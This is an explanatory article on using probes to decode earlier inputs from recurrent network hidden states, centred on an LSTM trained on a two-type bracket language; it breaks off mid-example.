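# What recurrent networks remember: decoding earlier inputs from hidden states, and why irrelevant inputs fade

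## What does it mean to recover an earlier input from a hidden state?

A recurrent neural network reads a sequence one element at a time, such as a character, a word or a slice of a sound recording. It carries a vector of numbers, called the hidden state, from each step to the next. Earlier inputs can affect later outputs only through this vector. Recovering an earlier input means using only the hidden state at a given step to work out what the network read one, five or fifty steps before. Experiments often find that inputs that are useful for later outputs stay recoverable, while the rest fade within a few steps.

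### A state of fixed size

At step t the network computes its new state from the old state and the new input x_t:

```
h_t = F(h_{t-1}, x_t)
```

The function F and its learned weights stay the same at every step. In the simplest design, the Elman network of 1990, which Jurafsky and Martin (2026) describe in *Speech and Language Processing*, F is little more than two matrix multiplications:

```
h_t = tanh(U h_{t-1} + W x_t + b)
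```

Training sets the matrices U and W and the offset b, and the function tanh keeps every entry of h_t between −1 and 1. An output layer then turns h_t into a prediction, such as a probability for each possible next character. Because each state feeds into the next, h_t is a function of all the inputs x_1, ..., x_t, so the first symbol of a long text can in principle leave a trace in the last state.

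A hidden state can distinguish only a limited number of input sequences. A state with d units, each stored in p bits, can take at most 2^(dp) different values, as Hewitt, Hahn and colleagues (2020) note in *RNNs can generate bounded hierarchical languages with optimal memory*. An alphabet of D symbols yields D^L sequences of length L, which exceeds 2^(dp) once L is large enough. Some different sequences must then end in the same state, and nothing computed from that state alone can tell them apart. *Repeat After Me* (Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues, 2024) uses this count to derive a bound on copying errors. If S is the set of states a model can be in, and the task is to repeat a uniformly random string of length L, the model fails with probability at least 1 − |S|/D^L.

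Jelassi and colleagues calculate that 1,000 numbers of 32 bits each can store at least 2,000 tokens (words or word pieces) from a vocabulary of 50,000. So a shortage of bits is unlikely to be the whole reason that a network of ordinary size loses a character after five steps. The training task also affects what the state keeps. Shiu's (2021) lecture *Recurrent Neural Networks*, which reproduces pages of a standard deep learning textbook, describes the state as a "lossy summary of the task-relevant aspects of the past sequence". A network that predicts the next word needs only enough of the past to predict the rest of the sentence. The textbook's most demanding case is a network whose state must hold enough information to approximately reconstruct the entire input.

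Transformers, the architecture behind most large language models, don't have to choose what to keep because they store the whole context and refer back to it, but the memory and computation this takes grow with the length of the text. Gu and Dao (2023) explain in *Mamba* that a recurrent model's small state makes each step efficient, but the model's performance is limited by how well that state compresses the past.

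### LSTMs and state space models

In an Elman network the same numbers have two jobs. They must serve the current prediction, and they must also carry forward whatever later predictions will need. The long short-term memory network, or LSTM, divides the work between two vectors, an output vector h and a cell vector c:

```
f_t = σ(W_f x_t + U_f h_{t-1} + b_f)        forget gate
i_t = σ(W_i x_t + U_i h_{t-1} + b_i)        input gate
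o_t = σ(W_o x_t + U_o h_{t-1} + b_o)        output gate
g_t = tanh(W_g x_t + U_g h_{t-1} + b_g)     candidate content
c_t = f_t ⊙ c_{t-1} + i_t ⊙ g_t             cell vector
h_t = o_t ⊙ tanh(c_t)                       output vector
```

The function σ squashes each entry into the range from 0 to 1, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. A gate is a vector of multipliers that the network computes at each step from the new input and the previous output vector. The forget gate scales the old cell vector, so an entry near 1 leaves the stored number almost unchanged and an entry near 0 erases it. The input gate scales the candidate content before the network adds it to the cell. If the forget entry is 1 and the input entry is 0, that cell entry passes through the step unchanged, so an LSTM can hold an early symbol while it reads later ones.

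In an LSTM, the output gate controls how much of the cell state c appears in h at the current step. The output layer receives h but does not receive c directly, so Jurafsky and Martin treat h as the information for the current decision and c as the store for later ones. When the output gate is closed, c can hold a value that has no effect on h, and a search for earlier inputs in h alone may miss it. For LSTMs, "hidden state" will therefore mean h and c together.

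State space models are the recurrent architecture of the Mamba language models, up to *Mamba-3* (2026). Their update is linear in the old state: h_t = A_t h_{t-1} + B_t x_t. In Mamba, the matrices A_t and B_t vary with the input, so they act much like the forget and input gates. In these models too, the output depends on the past only through the state, as Buitrago Ruiz and Gu (2025) write in *Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models*.

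### Probes, lag and chance

People can't detect an earlier input, such as a curly bracket, by looking at the few hundred real numbers in a hidden state, so researchers train a second model, called a probe, to detect it. Belinkov (2021) defines a probe in *Probing Classifiers* as a model that takes the internal representations of a trained network and predicts some property from them. The probe has its own labelled examples and is scored separately from the original network. The original network's weights stay frozen, so training the probe cannot change the states under study.

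The property can be anything with a label, such as a word's part of speech. For the study of memory it is an earlier input. Koppula, Sim and Chin (2018), in *Understanding Recurrent Neural State Using Memory Signatures*, trained a separate probe for every distance into the past:

```
estimate of x_{t-k} = q_k(h_t)
```

Here k is the lag, the number of steps since the network read an input, and q_k is the probe for that lag. The most recent symbol has lag 0. Some authors count from one, so their "fourth-to-last" character is at lag 3. The probe q_2 predicts the symbol from step t − 2 using only the state after step t. Studies also differ in which part of the state they give the probe. Koppula and colleagues used the cell vector, whereas Sennhauser and Berwick (2018), in *Evaluating the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Context-Free Grammars*, used h and c together.

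A probe's accuracy should be compared with chance, the best accuracy possible by guessing without access to the hidden state. If the probe must choose between two equally common bracket types, chance is one half. In English text, some characters are far more common than others, so always guessing the most common one is more accurate than picking characters uniformly at random. An input counts as recovered at a given lag when the probe beats chance on states it was not trained on.

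### Relevant and irrelevant inputs

An input is relevant at a given step if, given everything read so far, it can still change a correct answer at that step or later. Otherwise it is irrelevant. A relevant input may never affect an answer, because the sequence may end first or continue in a way that doesn't require it. Relevance doesn't depend on the network, so a badly trained network may lose relevant inputs and fill its state with irrelevant ones.

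Relevance depends on the task, and Gu and Dao discuss two synthetic tasks that show this. In the copying task, the model must repeat every token of its input, so each token is relevant until the model has reproduced it. In selective copying, the model must reproduce only certain marked tokens, which are spaced irregularly among filler tokens. The filler is never relevant, so a good model should retain no information about it.

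An input's relevance also changes as the sequence continues. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, "The flights the airline was canceling were full", the singular "airline" determines the verb "was", after which its number no longer matters for agreement. The network must remember that "flights" is plural until "were", even though that word came earlier. In real text, irrelevance is hard to establish because one can imagine a continuation in which almost any word matters. The next sentence might refer to the airline as "it", for example. This is a good reason to work with an artificial language, where one can calculate exactly which inputs still matter at each step.

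### The bracket language

The example that recurs in what follows is the language of correctly nested brackets of two types, square and curly. Linguists and computer scientists call it a Dyck language. One grammar rule generates all of it:

```
X → [ X ] X   or   { X } X   or   nothing
```

In a Dyck language, every opening bracket must have a matching closing bracket of the same type, and pairs may nest or follow one another but never cross, so `[ { } ]` belongs to the language and `[ { ] }` does not. These languages matter because Chomsky and Schützenberger proved that any context-free language can be built from a Dyck language with a few simple operations. Linguists have long used context-free languages to model nested sentence structure.

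The depth at a given point is the number of brackets opened and not yet closed. Hewitt and colleagues write it as a difference of counts:

```
depth(t) = openings in x_1 ... x_t  −  closings in x_1 ... x_t
```

Sennhauser and Berwick gave an LSTM the beginning of a string whose next character is a closing bracket, and asked it to predict whether that bracket is square or curly. The correct answer is always the type of the most recently opened bracket that is still open. When that bracket closes, the previous open bracket takes its place. A perfect solver therefore needs to remember only the open brackets, in order.

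Their example string `{ [ { } ] [` shows how open brackets are tracked. The third column lists them from oldest to newest.

| Step | Symbol read | Open brackets | Depth | Steps whose symbols are now irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `{` | `{` | 1 | none |
| 2 | `[` | `{ [` | 2 | none |
| 3 | `{` | `{ [ {` | 3 | none |
| 4 | `}` | `{ [` | 2 | 3, 4 |
| 5 | `]` | `{` | 1 | 2, 3, 4, 5 |
| 6 | `[` | `{ [` | 2 | 2, 3, 4, 5 |

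During the first three steps, every bracket is relevant because none has been closed. At step 4 the inner curly pair closes, and both of its brackets become irrelevant: replacing them with a square pair would not change the correct answers, whatever symbols follow. At step 5 the surrounding square pair closes and becomes irrelevant too. Step 6 opens a new bracket, which is immediately relevant and does not change the relevance of the earlier symbols.

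After step 6, the relevant symbols are the one at lag 0 and the opening curly bracket at lag 5. The four in between are irrelevant, although they are more recent than the bracket. This makes the language useful for separating the effects of age and relevance. A probe should do worst on the bracket if the network simply loses inputs with age, but should recover it more easily than the four irrelevant symbols if the network keeps what the task requires.

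The rows for steps 2 and 6 have the same list of open brackets. A network that kept only the relevant inputs could be in exactly the same state at both points, and then no probe could determine whether it had read two symbols or six. Keeping only the list saves a good deal of memory. Each open bracket takes one bit, for its type. Sennhauser and Berwick calculate that 50 bits are enough for a string of 100 characters, because at most 50 brackets can be open at once if all of them are to close by the end. A verbatim record needs up to two bits for every character read. No method can use less memory than the list requires. Hewitt and colleagues point out that k bracket types and m open brackets give k^m possible lists, each of which requires different closing brackets, so the network needs a different state for each. With two types and three open brackets, there are eight lists, which take three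 bits to distinguish.

Sennhauser and Berwick's term "relevant clause" can be confusing, because every symbol inside one is irrelevant in the sense used here. The term refers to the text between a closing bracket and its matching opening bracket, and any brackets inside that text have already been closed by the time the network must predict the closing bracket.

### Present, readable, used

The claim that the first bracket of a string "is still in the state" after step 6 means, at its weakest, that information about the bracket is present. States that follow a curly first bracket then differ, at least statistically, from states that follow a square one. The usual measure is mutual information, which is zero when knowing the state tells you nothing about the bracket. Belinkov notes that training a probe can be seen as an attempt to estimate this quantity.

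A stronger claim is that a given probe can read the information, meaning that the probe, with its particular form and training data, beats chance on fresh states. A state can contain information that a given probe can't read. For example, suppose a state has two units, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the bracket is square exactly when the units differ. The two units together determine the bracket, but a linear probe, which compares a weighted sum of the units with a threshold, can get at most three of the four combinations right, while a probe with a small hidden layer can get all four. A poor score may therefore be due to the probe's limits rather than to missing information in the state.

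The strongest claim is that the network uses the information, so that its outputs would change if the information were different. Readability does not establish this. Just after step 4 of the traced string, for example, no later correct answer depends on the curly pair that has just closed. A probe may well recover that pair anyway, because the network wrote it into its state and has not yet overwritten it.

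In early work, Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema (2017), in *Visualisation and 'Diagnostic Classifiers' Reveal how Recurrent and Recursive Neural Networks Process Hierarchical Structure*, took high probe accuracy as a sign that the network computes the probed quantity. They chose a linear probe so that the probe itself could do little computing. Belinkov objects that the probe and the network are trained separately, on different tasks, and that a successful probe shows that the states correlate with the property, but not that the network uses the property to make its predictions. To test that, researchers have to alter the state and see whether the output changes.

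## How is a probe for past inputs built, trained and scored?

A probing study trains two models in turn, first the network under study and then the probe:

1. Train the recurrent network on its own task, then freeze its weights.
2. Run the frozen network on fresh sequences.
3. Store its state after each step, or after a sample of steps.
4. Label each stored state with the quantity to recover, such as the bracket type read three steps earlier.
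5. Train the probe to predict the label from the state.
6. Test the probe on states from sequences it has not met, and compare its score with baselines.

A program can copy the labels for earlier inputs directly from the input sequence. Each sequence should go entirely into either the training set or the test set. Neighbouring states from the same sequence share almost their entire past, so if one is used for training and the other for testing, the probe can score well by recognising the sequence.

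Belinkov points out that a probe's score depends on the probe and its data as well as on the network and its training data.

### Auxiliary prediction tasks

The earliest probing studies that Belinkov lists, both from 2015, trained classifiers on fixed word vectors. In 2016 Shi, Padhi and Knight did the same with the states of a recurrent translation network. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Sentence Embeddings Using Auxiliary Prediction Tasks* (Adi, Kermany and colleagues, 2016) made the method a general test of what information a sentence vector keeps.

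The main sentence vector was the final output of an LSTM trained to reproduce whole sentences. The probes were trained on 150,000 Wikipedia sentences, with 25,000 more for tuning and 25,000 for testing. In one task, the probe predicted which of eight length bands a sentence fell into. Probes on the larger LSTM vectors were 82% to 87% accurate, compared with 20.1% for always guessing the most common band. In the other two tasks, the probe also received word vectors. It had to decide whether a given word occurs in the sentence in one, and which of two words comes first in the other.

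For the negative examples in the word task, Adi and colleagues first drew absent words from the whole corpus, but the probes tended to memorise which words were usually labelled present. They then used only absent words that were also positive examples for some other sentence, so the probe had to relate the word to the sentence vector.

On the order task, the largest LSTM vectors gave 91% accuracy, but a plain average of the word vectors, which contains no information about order, still gave 70%, where chance is 50%. Adi and colleagues then removed the sentence vector and trained the probe on the two words alone. Accuracy for the averaged vectors fell by only about three points, because English words tend to come in certain orders. Accuracy for the LSTM vectors fell much more, so they did hold information about order. Any study of memory can use a probe's score without the state as a baseline.

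The sentences in this study came from the LSTM's own training set, to test the vectors at their best. Sequences the network wasn't trained on are safer for measuring memory, because it may have memorised parts of its training data.

*What you can cram into a single $&!#\* vector* (Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2018) used stricter controls in its ten probing tasks. Each task has 100,000 training examples, divided equally among the classes. In the verb tense task, no target verb form occurs in both the training and the test set, so the probe can't succeed by memorising particular verbs. In another task, the probe predicts how deeply a sentence's grammatical tree is nested. Longer sentences usually have deeper trees, so Conneau and colleagues sampled sentences to remove this correlation. Bracket strings have a similar problem, because nesting depth varies with position in the string.

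### Diagnostic classification on nested arithmetic

Hupkes and colleagues used probes, which they called diagnostic classifiers, to choose between two accounts of how a network solves its task. The network was a gated recurrent unit (GRU), which is related to the LSTM but has a single state vector, here of 15 numbers. It read fully bracketed sums of whole numbers between −10 and 10 and had to output the value of each sum. It was trained on 3,000 sums of each length (one, two, four, five and seven numbers) and tested on sums of up to nine numbers.

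One way to solve such a sum is recursive. The solver works out the innermost bracket first and stores unfinished results on a stack, a list whose newest item comes off first. The other way is cumulative. The solver keeps one running total, adds or subtracts each number as it arrives, and stores only the signs it needs. Both give the right answer, but they require different numbers in the state along the way, as the expression `( 5 − ( ( 2 − 3 ) + 7 ) )` shows:

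| After reading | Recursive: value of the current bracket | Cumulative: running total |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | −1 | 6 |
| 7 | 6 | −1 |
| the last bracket | −1 | −1 |

Hupkes and colleagues trained one linear probe to predict each column from the GRU's states. On 5,000 expressions with nine numbers, the predictions correlated at 0.95 with the running total and at 0.52 with the recursive values. Another probe predicted whether the solver was currently adding or subtracting, with an accuracy of 0.98 to 1.0 for expressions of up to five numbers and 0.93 for nine.

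The comparison is stronger evidence than a single high score would be, because the same kind of probe was used on the same states for both targets. It is strong evidence against the recursive account but weaker evidence for the exact cumulative one, because the predicted totals drifted smoothly where the true totals jump. The fit was also poor for expressions such as `( 5 − ( 2 − ( 3 + 7 ) ) )`, in which all the closing brackets come last. These should be easy for a cumulative solver, which never needs the stored signs because no number follows a closing bracket. Hupkes and colleagues conclude that the GRU only roughly approximates the cumulative strategy.

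### Targets

The most direct target for a probe of memory is the symbol a fixed number of steps back. Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, had a probe predict the word two steps back, "I", from the state for "NLP" in "I love NLP". They limited the answers to about 1,000 words that each occurred between 100 and 1,000 times in their data.

In *Assessing incrementality in sequence-to-sequence models*, Ulmer, Hupkes and Bruni (2019) instead asked the yes-or-no question of whether a given token occurred at a given earlier step. They trained a separate classifier for each combination of current step, earlier step and token, using the five most frequent tokens. Most answers are "no", so they gave the rarer class more weight in training. They then averaged the accuracies over all steps, and one version of the average gave more weight to earlier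 steps further from the current one. A single average makes networks easy to compare, but it can't show whether a network loses old inputs or useless ones.

A target can also be a vector. In *Putting words in context*, Aina, Gulordava and Boleda (2019) trained a probe to reconstruct the whole vector of the word just read, and scored it by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way. This score gives partial credit when a state keeps some of a word's features but not its exact identity. The probe scored 0.84 on the first layer of their three-layer LSTM, 0.74 on the second and 0.64 on the third. Cosine similarity has no obvious chance level, so they used the average vector of the surrounding words as a baseline, which scored 0.35.

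Nesting depth is a useful target for bracket strings because it tests whether the hidden state holds a count of open brackets. A network could keep the depth and lose the bracket types, or the reverse. Sennhauser and Berwick trained a probe with a single numerical output to predict depth, and compared its predictions with a baseline that always guesses the average depth.

They also tried to recover the past symbols as one sequence, using a second LSTM, the decoder, that starts from the stored state and outputs the symbols from newest to oldest. One decoder covers all lags and can use relations between symbols. For example, after outputting a closing curly bracket, it can predict that the matching opening bracket is curly too. This helps recovery but makes the result at any one lag harder to interpret.

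Probes for a fixed lag can miss information that a network stores by something other than lag. Suppose a network stores open brackets by how recently they were opened, with the newest always in the same units, whatever its lag. The units that hold the bracket at lag 5 then depend on the rest of the string, so a linear probe for lag 5 may fail even though every open bracket is easy to decode by its place in that order. A second set of probes can test for this by predicting the newest open bracket, the second newest, and so on.

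### Which part of the state to read

In an LSTM the output vector h, the cell vector c and the gates are all available. Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018), in *Under the Hood*, compared them in a two-layer language model with 650 units per layer. The target was whether the sentence's main verb was singular or plural. For sentences in which the model preferred the correct verb form, the average accuracies were:

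| Layer | h | c | Forget gate | Input gate | Output gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Second | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.87 |

Probes trained on the gates do well here, but the gates contain no information about the past beyond what is in the previous output vector and the new input, because the LSTM computes them from those two. Probing a gate helps show what controls whether the LSTM keeps or erases information. Hupkes and colleagues note that gate values affect the network only after a multiplication and a nonlinear function, so a linear probe may be too simple for gates.

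Giulianelli and colleagues also found that a network can encode the same information differently at later steps. They trained a separate probe on the cell vector at each step from subject to verb, then tested each probe on every other step. Probes trained at the subject's step worked poorly later on, while probes trained at the steps in between worked on one another's states. A probe trained just after an input arrives may therefore fail five steps later even though the information is still there. Training a new probe for each lag avoids this problem.

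In a Mamba model, the recurrent state is much larger than the vector passed to the next layer. *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba* (2026) gives the state's shape as D_in × N per layer, where D_in is the number of channels and N is the number of state entries in each. A layer with 1,536 channels and 16 entries in each has a state of 24,576 numbers.

A probe trained directly on this state can fail. *Lost in State Space* (2026) tested the raw states of a frozen Mamba model with 130 million parameters as sentence vectors. The states pointed in almost exactly the same direction, with an average cosine similarity of 0.9999 between pairs, and a probe trained on them did no better than always naming the most common class. The model's learned output projection made more of the information available to a linear probe. The failure doesn't show that the raw states lacked the information, because nearly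 parallel states can still differ in small ways that matter. Subtracting the average state and rescaling each entry before training the probe is a sensible precaution, and it loses no information because both operations are reversible.

*Excess Separability* (2026) states the general rule that a failed linear probe shows only that the property is not linearly decodable at the place the probe read.

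### Linear, multilayer and sequence probes

A linear probe has few weights, trains quickly and can do little computation of its own. It also suits h, because a typical output layer starts with a weighted sum of the same numbers. However, it can miss information that is encoded nonlinearly. Conneau and colleagues built large training sets partly so that researchers could use multilayer probes to look for such information.

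*On the data requirements of probing* (2022) explains that larger probes need more examples and may learn to compute the property themselves. To check for the latter, researchers also test them on random labels. This concern is greatest when the decoder has its own memory. Reporting results for both a linear probe and a small multilayer probe shows how much they depend on the choice of probe. Belinkov notes that in a few studies the more complex probes scored higher but ranked the networks in much the same order.

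The choice of probe design can affect the score far more than the random start used in training. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) measured both effects on text classification, using a score for which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Picking the best of several random starts instead of the median one added 0.011 on average. Replacing a linear probe with the best design, an attention probe, added 0.109. But attention probes combine vectors from many positions in a text. A probe in a memory study must use only the current state, because otherwise it could find an old input in an old state.

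### Scoring by lag and relevance

The basic score is an error rate for each lag k and each group g, where g is either "relevant" or "irrelevant":

```
error(g, k) = wrong predictions in group g at lag k
              ÷ all predictions in group g at lag k
```

Plotting the probe's error against lag gives one curve for relevant inputs and one for irrelevant inputs. Merging the two groups can make accuracy appear to decline with age even if it declines in neither group. Suppose the error is 2% for relevant brackets and 40% for irrelevant ones at every lag. Older brackets are more likely to have closed, so suppose the relevant share falls from 60% at lag 1 to 20% at lag 10. The merged error then rises from about 17% to 32%.

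Each point on a curve needs its own chance level. The 50% for two equally common bracket types applies only if the score ignores whether the bracket was opening or closing. When some answers are more common than others, the comparison is with the majority baseline, the score for always giving the most common answer. Position can also help predict the answer, so *Refit the Probe* (2026) used the best guess from position alone as its baseline. For a task with six possible answers, this baseline was 17.7%, slightly above the 16.7% expected from uniform guessing.

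The untrained baseline measures how much of the past the architecture carries forward before training, and the difference from the trained network is the effect of training. The comparison is fair only if both probes have the same amount of data, and the size of the difference can depend on that amount. When Zhang and Bowman cut the probe's data to 1%, accuracy on their grammar tasks fell much further for untrained networks than for trained ones.

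Finally, researchers should train the network itself several times from different random weights. Even a thousand states from one network are little evidence of what training usually produces. Ulmer and colleagues trained 15 networks of each kind. Hupkes and colleagues trained 20 simple recurrent networks, and three of them never learned the structure of the expressions.

### From error rate to bits

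An error rate can be turned into a minimum amount of information in the state. Let B be the type of an earlier bracket, with square and curly equally likely, so that B carries one bit. Let s be the state, G the probe's guess, and e the probability that the guess is wrong. Write E for the event of an error, and H(e) for the uncertainty, in bits, about an event with probability e:

```
H(e) = −e log2(e) − (1 − e) log2(1 − e)

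I(B; s) ≥ I(B; G)             the guess depends on B only through s
        = 1 − H(B | G)        B carries one bit
        = 1 − H(E | G)        given the guess, B and E determine each other
        ≥ 1 − H(e)            knowing the guess cannot add uncertainty about E
```

Here I(B; s) is the mutual information between the bracket and the state. With an error of 25%, H(e) is 0.81, so the state holds at least 0.19 bits about the bracket. The relation is far from proportional:

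| Error rate | Minimum information (bits) |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 40% | 0.03 |
| 25% | 0.19 |
| 10% | 0.53 |
| 5% | 0.71 |
| 1% | 0.92 |

An error of 25% is halfway between chance and perfection, but the minimum information it guarantees is less than a fifth of a bit. The states may hold more. Suppose half of all states reveal the bracket exactly and the other half reveal nothing. The best probe is then wrong a quarter of the time, but the states hold half a bit on average. This is the maximum for that error, because the information is at most 1 − 2e bits if no probe can do better than an error of e.

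A probe that outputs probabilities often gives a better lower bound. Its average log loss on test data, measured in bits, replaces H(e). In the example, a probe that gave the correct answer a probability of 100% on the clear states and 50% on the others would have a log loss of 0.5 bits, and the bound would be exactly half a bit.

For strings with a fixed pattern of opening and closing brackets, we can add these minimum amounts over brackets whose types are independent. The two brackets of a matching pair always have the same type, so the sum should include only one of them.

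### A design for a 20-unit bracket network

Sennhauser and Berwick trained their LSTM on 100-character strings from a set of a million. Its error on closing brackets fell to about 1% at 20 units, so that is a convenient size to study. They reported neither an untrained baseline nor matched strings, and a fuller design would add both.

The first step is to train ten such networks from different random weights, saving each set of starting weights as the untrained baseline. The state to probe has 40 numbers, 20 from h and 20 from c. The probe's data come from freshly generated strings, with one state taken from each at a random step between 20 and 60. This range leaves room for ten lags and avoids the last third of the string, where Sennhauser and Berwick's generator becomes less and less likely to open new brackets.

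To label a state, a program tracks the list of open brackets, which are the relevant ones. For the string traced earlier, `{ [ { } ] [`, the state after the last symbol gets these labels:

| Lag | Symbol | Type to predict | Group | Lag of matching bracket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | `[` | square | relevant | none |
| 1 | `]` | square | irrelevant | 4 |
| 2 | `}` | curly | irrelevant | 3 |
| 3 | `{` | curly | irrelevant | 2 |
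| 4 | `[` | square | irrelevant | 1 |
| 5 | `{` | curly | relevant | none |

The last column matters because a probe can recover a closed bracket from its partner. The square bracket at lag 4 has the same type as the one at lag 1, which may be much easier to decode from the state. Results for irrelevant opening brackets should therefore be broken down by the partner's lag.

Lags 1 to 10 and two groups make 20 combinations. Each combination has 20,000 states for training its probe, 5,000 for tuning and 5,000 for testing. Equal numbers prevent a group from looking worse because its probe had less data. Every string also has a copy with square and curly brackets exchanged, which stays in the same set as the original. This makes the two bracket types equally common, so chance accuracy is 50% for every combination.

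Each combination gets two probes, a linear one with 40 weights and an offset, and one with a single hidden layer of 40 units. This makes 800 probes for ten trained networks and their ten untrained copies. At an error rate of 25%, a test set of 5,000 examples gives a standard error of about 0.6 percentage points. Differences between the ten networks will probably be larger, so the curves should show the spread across networks.

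Even then, the two groups differ in more than relevance. Relevant brackets are always opening brackets, and a string in which an old bracket is still open tends to be more deeply nested. A probe can detect differences like these instead of relevance. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) describes probes for whether a prompt comes from a test of a language model or from ordinary use. When the two kinds of prompt also differed in format, the probes reached nearly 100% accuracy by relying on format. The remedy was to train on both kinds of prompt in both formats.

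For brackets, the remedy is a matched pair of strings in which the same bracket is still open in one and closed in the other. Here the bracket under test is the curly one at lag 4:

| Version | Lag 4 | Lag 3 | Lag 2 | Lag 1 | Lag 0 | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | `{` | `[` | `]` | `[` | `]` | `{` |
| Closed | `{` | `}` | `[` | `[` | `]` | `[` |

In the open version, a square pair opens and closes inside the curly bracket. In the closed version, the curly bracket closes first, then a square bracket opens and stays open. Both versions can begin with any shared text before the tested bracket. The shared ending, here `[ ]`, can have any length as long as it doesn't close a bracket opened before it. Endings of one to eight symbols place the tested bracket at lags 3 to 10. Lag 2 leaves no room for a shared ending, so the last symbols differ, and at lag 1 the depths differ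 too.

Each feature of the comparison removes a rival explanation for a difference in error:

| Control | Confound it removes |
|---|---|
| The tested bracket has the same lag in both versions | Fading with age |
| It is an opening bracket in both | A difference between how the network stores opening and closing brackets |
| Both strings have the same length and the same ending | Effects of position and of the latest inputs |
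| Both have the same depth | A heavier memory load in one version |
| The type of the tested bracket is independent of the other types, apart from its own partner's | Reading the answer from another open bracket |
| The untrained copies read the same pairs | Effects of symbol order that arise without learning |

The open and closed versions need separate probes. A probe trained on open brackets might fail on closed ones only because the network has changed how it stores them.

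The versions still differ in one way that makes the closed bracket easier to decode, because its type appears again in the string when its partner closes it. If the error is still higher for closed brackets than for open ones in the trained networks, but not in their untrained copies, then training has produced that difference in error.

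## What did the bracket experiment find?

Sennhauser and Berwick presented their bracket experiment in November 2018 at BlackboxNLP, a workshop on analysing neural networks for language. Their LSTM kept the types of open brackets almost perfectly, while decoding accuracy for the types of closed brackets fell to chance within about ten characters. Two other results are harder to reconcile with this pattern. The nesting depth was difficult to decode with a probe, and the network did badly on strings unlike those it had trained on.

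### The strings, the task and the network

The corpus has one million strings of 100 characters. The program that writes them makes two kinds of random choice. With probability P_b a new pair of brackets will enclose further brackets, and with probability P_c another pair will follow it:

```
P_b = r_b · s(l)
P_c = r_c · s(l)
s(l) = min(1, 3 − 3l/100)
```

Here l is the number of characters written so far. The program draws r_b and r_c once per string, each between 0.4 and 0.8, so some strings nest deeply and others are long rows of shallow pairs. The factor s(l) stays at 1 for the first two thirds of the string and then falls to zero. Sennhauser and Berwick chose these probabilities to get a wide spread of both nesting depth and distance, which is the number of characters between a closing bracket and its partner.

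The next bracket always closes an earlier one, and the network outputs the probability that it is curly rather than square. The network turns each symbol into five numbers and feeds them to one LSTM layer of 2 to 50 units. Training often got stuck in poor solutions, so Sennhauser and Berwick started each network on strings of 50 characters before moving to the full length. They trained on half of the corpus and tested on the other half.

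The test error was 0.38% with 50 units and about 1% with 20. An average can hide poor results on hard cases, so the experiment also measured the longest distance and the greatest depth that a network of each size could handle with an error of 5%. The number of units needed grew exponentially with both.

### Which past characters stayed readable?

For the probing experiment, Sennhauser and Berwick froze the 20-unit network and trained the LSTM decoder described earlier on its states. They scored the decoder only on whether it identified the bracket type, square or curly, not on whether it distinguished opening from closing brackets.

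For the fourth-to-last character (lag 3), the decoder's error was below 1.8% if the character was relevant and 33% if it was irrelevant. By about the tenth-to-last character (lag 9), the decoder could not recover irrelevant characters at all.

A decoding error of 1.8% means the hidden state holds at least 0.87 bits about the bracket's type, while an error of 33% means it holds at least 0.085 bits about the irrelevant character. If no decoder could get below 33%, the state holds at most 0.34 bits about that character, still far less than it holds about the bracket.

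The result at lag 3 also shows that the state holds more than the next answer. If the bracket at lag 3 is still open, at least one of the three brackets after it must be open too, because an odd number of brackets can't all pair off with one another. The next closing bracket must match the most recent open bracket, whose type is independent of the type at lag 3. If the state held only the next answer, the decoder would therefore do no better than chance at lag 3, but it was right more than 98% of the time.

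### Other differences between open and closed brackets

The large gap at lag 3 may not be due to relevance, because the two groups of characters also differ in other ways. Every relevant character is an opening bracket, while exactly half of the irrelevant characters in any string are closing brackets. Among the last few characters, at least half of the irrelevant ones are closing brackets, because a closing bracket always comes after its partner.

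A network could treat `]` and `}` as one symbol and still answer every question correctly, because both remove the newest open bracket from the list. Some of the 33% error may therefore come from closing-bracket types that the network never stored in its state, rather than types it stored and then lost.

The surrounding characters also differ. If an opening bracket at lag 3 is still open, at most one of the three characters after it can be a closing bracket, whereas if it has closed, at least one of them must be. If reading a closing bracket degraded everything in the state, closed brackets would be harder to recover on average, even in a network that didn't distinguish between what it needed and what it didn't. The matched pairs proposed earlier would reduce this problem.

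The decoder can sometimes infer a closed bracket's type from its partner, so the true gap may be larger than measured.

Later work suggests that the missing untrained baseline could have scored surprisingly well. In *Precision, Stability, and Generalization*, Dave, Giles and colleagues (2024) gave LSTMs random weights, froze them, and trained only a final classifier to tell correctly nested strings from slightly altered ones. With two bracket types and 4 units, the classifier was right 70% of the time on average, compared with 87% when the whole network was trained. An untrained LSTM therefore carries some usable information about bracket strings.

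Sennhauser and Berwick also assume that an LSTM uses its limited memory "efficiently" and so discards irrelevant information, and they infer that whatever a probe can recover is relevant to the task. This reasoning is circular in the experiment on past characters, which tests whether the network discards irrelevant information. The result also contradicts a strict version of the assumption, since the decoder still beat chance on irrelevant characters at lag 3. Memory is not obviously scarce either, because a 50-unit network carries 100 real numbers from step to step and the list of open brackets never needs more than 50 bits. For transformers trained on brackets, *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) combines probes with interventions to test whether the network uses what a probe finds.

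### Why was depth hard to read?

The depth probe, a single dense layer, was off by an average of 7.04 levels for networks with 2 units and 1.34 levels for networks with 50. With 2 units, it could only distinguish depths close to zero from depths close to the average. Sennhauser and Berwick conclude that the state preserves depth only marginally.

This looks odd for a network that stores a list of open brackets, because the depth is the length of the list. But their task doesn't require the length. Consider a solver with a row of 50 bits, all 0 at the start, where 0 stands for square and 1 for curly. An opening bracket pushes every bit one place to the right and writes its own type in the first place. A closing bracket moves every bit back one place to the left. The solver always answers with the first bit:

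```
start           0 0 0 0 ...
after {         1 0 0 0 ...
after [ {       1 0 0 0 ...
```

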